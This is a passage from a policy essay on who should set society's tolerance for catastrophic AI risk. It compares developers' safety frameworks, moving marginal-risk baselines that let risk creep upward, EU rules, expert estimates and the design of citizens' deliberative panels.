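SaferAI's scores have limits. The reviewers graded only what companies had published, so they could underrate a company with good private practices or overrate one that breaks its promises. They used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other reviewers rank some companies differently. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while a project called AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it looked at more than the frameworks. But reviewers broadly agree that the overall standard is low. In the Future of Life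 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and a credible long-term strategy for managing risk.

### How a moving baseline lets risk climb

Many developers consider marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline, instead of total risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this approach generally sensible. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, and there is little point in restricting a model for providing information that anyone can find with a search engine.

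A developer's estimate of how much risk its model adds depends on the baseline, which could be an unaided human, the technology of 2023, the developer's previous model or competitors' existing products. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed models before adding safeguards, while Meta asked whether a model enabled something that no existing tool, including other companies' models, could do. The same model could therefore count as dangerous at one company and harmless at another. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they mean.

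Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack is 0.1% in 2023. Developers agree to release a model only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already on the market. Each new model adds 0.09 points, so it passes:

| Models released since 2023 | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the latest model | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – | – |
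| 1 | 0.19% | 0.09 points | 0.09 points |
| 2 | 0.28% | 0.09 points | 0.18 points |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.09 points | 0.90 points |
| 50 | 4.60% | 0.09 points | 4.50 points |

After 50 releases, or five years at ten releases a year, the risk is 46 times its starting level, even though nobody has broken the rule. If developers had measured every model against a 2023 baseline, the second one would have failed. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep", and Ziosi and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

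Percentages can also hide how much a risk has grown. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they want developers to state the increase in absolute terms. They also recommend using marginal risk mainly for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. An AI system cannot escape human control in a world without AI, so against that baseline, the marginal risk of such an escape is the whole risk.

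Some developers let a competitor's behaviour change their own safety requirements. Under the policy that SaferAI reviewed, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI has a similar clause, but it must confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and still keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

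The logic is reasonable as long as the rival's model stays available, because an attacker who can already use that model gains little from a second one. But a regulator might later force the rival to fix or withdraw the model. By then several other companies may have weakened their own safeguards to match, so the danger would remain.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for a moving baseline on the grounds that a fixed one could hold back careful developers while careless ones carry on. That may be true, but it is the same excuse as before, and it is now part of company policy. According to Ziosi and colleagues, European transport regulators avoid the gradual rise in risk by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. A limit on the total risk from all developers would also work, but no developer can impose one on the others.

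### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to an official requirement to set a risk tolerance. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Measure 4.1, signatories must set a clear, measurable threshold of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. They must also explain how these thresholds guide their decisions, justify why the approach ensures safety, and leave a margin for error and for safeguards that fail.

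That is more than most frameworks offer, but the Code doesn't set the level. If one signatory would accept a 1% yearly chance of a disaster and another only 1 in 100,000, each could try to justify its own figure. Ziosi and colleagues note that signatories can also report their estimates as ratings, such as "moderate" or "critical", instead of figures. California's law on frontier AI is similar. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, but each company decides what its framework says, and a vague one contains fewer commitments that the company could be fined for breaking.

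### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of the two leading American developers each published plans to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also withhold new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improve, and wait 14 days before using each new model in its own capabilities research.

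None of these steps specifies how much risk is acceptable. Amodei did not say what level of risk would justify waiting longer than six weeks or 14 days. The condition on releases comes closer, because someone at Anthropic will have to decide when the filters are good enough, and that decision will imply a level of misuse the company is willing to accept. The announcement also shows that a developer can slow down alone, although forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If that estimate is right, it supports Kaplan's point about acting alone.

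According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a broader proposal that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely words.

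This would be a capability threshold shared by the whole industry, which would answer the complaint about rivals because everyone would stop at the same point. But it does not define how safe "adequate" is. Altman and Brockman also said that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Taken literally, that ranks two outcomes but does not specify what chance of losing control they would accept to build it. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even a perfect measure of capability would not determine how much risk is tolerable.

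### A use for experts and developers

Experts are still the best people to ask for estimates. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, but the researchers know the technology, and the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate. In a Delphi study, experts also give written reasons that others can check. They can also estimate what precautions would achieve, which a regulator applying HSE's rule on reasonably practicable measures would need to know as much as the total risk.

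Disagreements among experts are easier to use once someone else has set a tolerance. For example, a tolerance of 1.4 in 10,000 a year came from the Australian poll. The forecasters with strong records put the risk of extinction below that, at 0.5 in 10,000 a year. The AI experts in the same contest put it at about three times the tolerance, and Hubinger put it at 75 or more times the tolerance. A regulator would then know which disagreement to look into, and could require developers to reduce the risk until even the more worried experts put it below the tolerance.

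There is a case for letting developers set a tolerance for the time being. They see their models months before anyone else does, they can act on a limit the same day, and no government has yet given them one. Publishing even a poorly chosen tolerance would also be better than keeping it hidden. Suppose five developers each declared that they would accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing extinction. If the risks were independent, anyone could calculate that together the developers were claiming the right to a 31% chance of extinction by 2100, and could object. Developers' current tolerances are unstated, so nobody can check whether they are stricter or laxer than that.

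Letting companies set the risk threshold only makes sense as a stopgap, with a public body ready to replace their number. The experts in the GovAI survey disliked even temporary company control. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, doesn't claim that role for them either. It writes that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires inclusive public discussion and input from many kinds of people.

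### The five tests and the test question

Experts and developers do best on information because they understand the systems better than anyone else, though Field's survey suggests that many know little about the arguments for catastrophe. They do badly on inclusion because even the largest survey covered only a few thousand people, all of them AI researchers. The Delphi experts rated users and the general public as most exposed to AI's risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to developers and governments. If developers set the tolerance, they would be setting it for people more exposed to the risks than they are.

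Developers have more choice than anyone else because they can stop development, a decision the public can't make for them. Estimates from experts and developers are relevant in that they address the right harm, but they don't address how much risk is acceptable. Of these criteria, developers do worst on independence, because a lax limit lets them sell more. Academics are more independent, though some rely on the companies for money or future jobs.

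Neither experts nor developers have said what probability of a given harm would be acceptable. Experts have predicted how likely extinction is, with estimates ranging from about 0.5 to more than 105 in 10,000 per year. Developers have specified part of a risk tolerance, the severity of the harm. OpenAI sets it at thousands of deaths and xAI at a hundred, but neither gives a probability.

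## Deliberative panels

In a deliberative panel, a small group of ordinary people spends days studying what chance of extinction to tolerate, because a whole population can't meet to discuss it. Supporters believe the group's conclusion shows what everyone else would think if they had the same opportunity.

### How a panel works

Organisers usually invite a large number of people at random. They then hold a lottery among those who agree to take part, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains, and set quotas so that the panel resembles the population. Suppose 800 people volunteer for 100 places, and half of them have degrees, compared with 30% of all adults. The organisers would draw 30 members from the 400 graduates and 70 from the other 400, so a volunteer without a degree would be more than twice as likely to get a place as one with a degree.

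*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sketches an assembly that would advise the British government on the risks of AI persuasion. Its 100 members would match the population in region, age, gender, education and home ownership. They would meet for six full days and four evenings, 60 hours in total, and hear from experts, interest groups and the government.

On most panels, members question the witnesses and then talk in small groups, where a facilitator tries to keep confident speakers from dominating. A citizens' assembly or citizens' jury normally ends with a vote and a written report. A deliberative poll ends with a private questionnaire that members also answered at the start, so the organisers can measure how much the members' views have changed.

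### From the panel's verdict to the public's

The argument for treating a panel's limit as society's tolerance is:

1. The panel represents the people exposed to the risk.
2. Its members learn enough to understand the choice.
3. They weigh reasons and don't just give in to pressure or one-sided evidence.
4. So their limit is what the public would accept on reflection.

Even a random panel can misrepresent the public by chance. If half the population would refuse a given risk, a panel of 100 will usually contain 40 to 60 people who refuse it, and a panel of 40 will usually contain 14 to 26. Small panels can also miss unusual views entirely. A view that 1% of the public holds has a 37% chance of being absent from a panel of 100.

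Volunteers also differ from people who ignore the invitation. Quotas can correct for differences in education, but differences in free time or interest in AI are harder to correct for. The EPFL AI Center, which organised a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025, aimed for a panel as representative as possible given that members had to attend four full days in person. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking volunteers about their attitudes and setting quotas for those too, as Britain's climate assembly did in 2020.

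There is decent evidence that panels reason well. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that panel discussions are high-quality, can overcome polarisation and are hard for elites to manipulate through framing. However, panel members may be easier to steer on extinction risk, because they have no experience of it against which to check what experts tell them.

A referendum occasionally shows whether the public agrees with a panel. In 2017, 64% of an Irish citizens' assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and a year later 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But in 2024, 68% of Irish voters rejected an amendment on family and 74% rejected one on care. Both had grown out of another assembly, though the government had changed the wording. These rejections show that a panel can't reliably predict what people will vote for, but they don't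 prove the panel wrong about what people would think after days of study, because most voters had not done any.

### What AI panels have discussed

No panel on AI appears to have set a numerical tolerance for catastrophe. Most have dealt with everyday uses of AI, where the harms are smaller and more familiar.

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence brought together 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states by video for eight days. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) reports that the members heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists about systems that use health records, faces, browsing histories and administrative data. The members saw both benefits and dangers in these systems, and agreed that violating people's human or civil rights is a serious harm even if the AI is "technically correct". Most also wanted government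 agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm.

By the end, nearly all the panel members felt able to explain what AI is and does. But in the Rutgers survey, most daily users also said they understood the basics and then scored no better than chance. A panel on extinction risk should therefore test what its members have learned.

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants consistently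 wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. The participants' tolerance, like HSE's, depended on somebody being in control, but they did not say how often they would accept a serious mistake by an agent.

A month earlier, the same laboratory had held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado deliberated. Control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively, helped the organisers separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

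The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a larger but much shallower exercise with OpenAI in June 2023. Its report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), describes how 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about how to make AI safe and could add their own. They ranked oversight, understanding and governance above every specific risk. The organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. That may have made sense for an exercise meant to guide tests of language models, but in an exercise on extinction risk it would have removed the views of everyone whose tolerance is zero.

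In Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, Alexey Prokhorenko, a member of a small discussion group, says that a risk of 2% or 5% would still be unacceptable. This gives an upper bound on one person's tolerance but doesn't establish how far below that the limit should be. According to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), the group agreed after five weeks on a set of policies, starting with precautions on data centres' use of energy and water.

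Some panels that discuss AI thresholds consist of specialists. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two meetings of people from universities, industry, civil society and government. The experts in the GovAI survey favoured similar panels. Specialists know more about AI than a panel of 100 people picked by lot, but many have a professional stake in the outcome, and they can't show what the public would accept. Specialists sometimes recognise these limits. A stakeholder assembly of 99 people in Edinburgh led to a report recommending a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

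A British project may soon provide a better test. The Odyssean Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, began in February 2026 with forecasting exercises by AI risk experts and followed them with a National Citizens' Assembly on AI, due to finish in November.

### The audience at Harvard

About 180 people chose to attend the Harvard event of March 2026, a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience then had 13 minutes for questions. The event had no lottery to select the audience and no rival team of experts.

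*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 attendees answered the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. But they chose from broad ranges, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

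Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so they diverged during the event. A panel chosen by lottery would probably include far more newcomers, so its estimates might shift further than this audience's did under the same programme.

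Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human data. But nobody on stage was assigned to argue the opposite case. The newcomers may have changed their minds for good reasons, but we can't tell how many would have changed them after hearing an equally prepared opponent. Soares and Kestin, who also wrote up the survey, acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after such a talk.

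### Two panels that shaped a limit

Panels on other technologies have had more influence. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of 16 people under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. Ministers picked the members, who included doctors, lawyers and social workers, rather than choosing citizens by lot, but the committee still had to answer a moral question on behalf of everyone else.

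In 1984 the committee recommended that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The first trace of the body's axis appears at about that time, which gave the committee a reason to choose that limit, though the biology did not require that exact number. Three members opposed all embryo research, and their dissent appeared in the report. Parliament adopted the 14-day limit in 1990, and many other countries copied it.

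The committee set a firm limit of 14 days without settling what an embryo is worth. However, anyone can check whether a laboratory has passed 14 days, an advantage that a panel on AI would lack. In that respect, the committee's limit is more like a capability threshold than a limit on the chance of extinction.

In 2016, the South Australian government asked a jury of about 350 citizens, chosen by lot, whether the state should store other countries' high-level nuclear waste for money. Two-thirds rejected the plan under any circumstances. Jurors doubted the economic forecasts, distrusted the government's ability to manage the project, and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. Their verdict helped to stop the project. The premier suggested a referendum, but the opposition withdrew its support and he dropped the plan the following year.

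The jurors did not say how small the chance of a leak would have to be. Much of their objection was about who would run the project and who had agreed to it, and lowering the chance of a leak would not have fixed that. A panel on AI might similarly decline to name a limit because its members don't trust developers to keep to it. A government should treat that refusal as a finding, not a failure of the panel.

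### A panel for the test question

"What yearly chance of extinction would you tolerate?" is a hard question to answer from nothing. It is easier to choose between two options, such as these:

- Developers go ahead now. AI brings large benefits, which the organisers describe in detail, and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone.
- Everyone waits ten years. The same benefits then arrive without that risk.

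A member who prefers to wait sees the same two options again with a lower risk, and one who prefers to go ahead sees them with a higher risk. Suppose there are seven risk levels, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, each a tenth of the one before. Three choices are enough to find each member's limit to within a factor of ten, unless it lies outside that range.

The organisers would then repeat the exercise with delays of one year and 50 years. Someone who would accept a 1 in 100,000 risk to avoid waiting ten years should accept at least as large a risk to avoid waiting 50, because the longer delay is worse. A member who accepts less risk to avoid the longer delay has probably misunderstood the question. A member who gives the same answer for every delay may object to trading risk against delay at all. The panel should let members say so, or answer that nobody should ever build the technology.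 The final report has to state the delay alongside the risk limit, because people may tolerate more risk to avoid a longer delay.

Members also need help with the numbers. A printed page can hold a square of 100 by 100 dots, one of them red, and coin tosses give a second way to picture the same odds:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Total chance by 2100 | One red dot among | About as likely as tossing |
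|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1% | a tenth of a page | 10 heads in a row |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.74% | 1 page | 13 heads in a row |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0074% | 100 pages | 20 heads in a row |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000074% | 10,000 pages | 27 heads in a row |

Two teams of experts would prepare the evidence, one that takes extinction seriously and one that considers it far-fetched. Each would comment on the other's draft, and both would sign a list of points they agree on. Half of the small groups would hear one team first and half the other. If the order changed people's limits tenfold, the organisers would know that the presentation had too much influence.

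Members should write down a provisional limit on acceptable risk before they see any forecasts. If they first hear that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, they may come to regard 5% as normal. They can revise the limit later, and the organisers can publish both versions.

One persuasive member might skew a single panel's result, so it would be worth running five panels of 100 people with different facilitators. A government could trust the rough size of the answer if all five medians fell between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, but not if they ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million.

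Panels typically reach high rates of agreement, as *From Clicks to Consensus* notes, which can hide a minority that gave way. Private ballots would help, and so would a report that shows the whole spread of views. Here is an invented result for 500 members:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Members who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35% |
| 1 in 1 million | 52% |
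| 1 in 100 million | 75% |

A bare majority would accept a risk of 1 in a million, but a limit that three-quarters could accept would have to be 1 in 100 million. The remaining quarter would accept none of these risks. A poll would leave the government to choose between majority rule and a more cautious rule, but panel members could debate which is fairer and vote on that too.

### Objections

Whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. In the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise, the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements that people compared, but participants wrote the five ranked highest, so the organisers had missed what people cared about most. Panel members should therefore be able to add questions and call their own witnesses.

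Outside review also helps, if the reviewers are independent enough. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for the forum on AI agents for balance and accuracy. One reviewer, the Collective Intelligence Project, had also announced a partnership with the forum in its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. Two rival teams would be a stronger safeguard than a friendly reviewer, because each would have a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

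Polls give reason to doubt that lay members can handle very small probabilities. But AI researchers also gave inconsistent answers when the wording of a question changed, and they didn't have the days of practice or the page of dots that a panel can provide. Organisers can check whether members treat 1 in 10,000 differently from 1 in a million. If they don't, the panel's report should not give a number. It could still include comparisons that members understood, such as that AI should be at least as safe as a nuclear plant.

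A related worry is that people stop paying attention to remote dangers. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) calls this "existential fatigue" and argues that it paralyses public debate about how much existential risk, if any, is acceptable. Panel members have at least set aside time for the subject, but the limit they choose then needs the support of a tired public.

Panels are also slow. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a British public dialogue that was part of a project running from November 2023 to March 2025, but the report came out only in January 2026. Several generations of AI models appeared in that time. This delay would be a serious problem if a panel had to approve each model, but a risk tolerance can stay in force while models change. The blog post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*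 sensibly proposes leaving technical incidents and emergencies to specialists. Assemblies would decide beforehand how much risk society will bear and how far officials may go in a crisis, and could review afterwards whether officials had stayed within those limits.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a faster process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult people around the world, which could produce draft principles within months. Online discussions between people would then correct the draft, and citizens' assemblies could replace it later. Landemore acknowledges that the chatbot stage would miss people who don't use AI, and that the companies would control the models that summarise the answers. These problems are more serious when the public is setting a limit on what those companies may do than when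 it is listing its hopes and fears.

Nobody elects the members of a panel, and nobody can vote them out. One answer to this objection is to let the panel advise and an elected body decide, as Parliament did with the 14-day rule. The British assembly in *Democratic AI is Possible* would receive a public reply from the government, so ministers who ignored it would at least have to do so openly. Defenders of panels often reply instead that AI executives lack a mandate too. Sam Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. This is true, but it is a weaker answer because it shows only that panels are no worse than executives in this respect.

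The remaining objection, and the hardest to meet, is that one country's panel cannot consent for the rest of the world. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several ways to deliberate globally, including a single assembly chosen by lot from many countries and a network of local dialogues that follow a common plan. In an assembly of 1,000 people with seats in proportion to population, India and China would each have more than 170 members, the United States about 41 and Australia three.

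A global assembly is possible in practice. Landemore mentions a forum that Meta held in 2022 on harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. A climate assembly of 100 people from around the world met online in 2021, though no government had to act on its conclusions. Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make global deliberation part of international AI governance, which could give that deliberation more weight.

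In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, call for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that evaluators who judge companies by the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Washington and Beijing might accept a limit from a worldwide panel more readily than one from either capital, but they would still have to agree to enforce it.

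### The five tests

Panels can be inclusive within one country, because a lottery reaches people who never use AI and would never attend a public meeting. Children and future people are still left out, but some members could speak for them. In 2015, for example, the organisers of a planning exercise in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to argue as if they were living in 2060. This offers more than a poll does, though it is uncertain whether people can really think themselves into that position.

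The main strength of panels is how well they inform participants, since no other source gives ordinary people days to question experts who disagree. Panels could also fully meet the relevance test by discussing only extinction from AI. So far they have mostly discussed privacy, discrimination and AI agents, and their answers on those topics can't be applied to extinction.

Panel members have a real choice only if their verdict can affect the decision. South Australia's jury helped to end a project that the government had wanted. OpenAI promised the Collective Intelligence Project only that it would consider the findings and respond. If developers could proceed regardless of a panel's verdict, its members would have no more power to refuse the risk than people answering a poll.

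Most panel members have no financial stake in the answer, but the organisations behind a panel may. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the forum on AI agents. Zhang recommends that public research funders pay for assemblies and their evaluation by academics, to keep them independent of corporate interests. A government that hopes to attract AI investment also has a stake, so public funding would work best if neither ministers nor companies could choose the witnesses.
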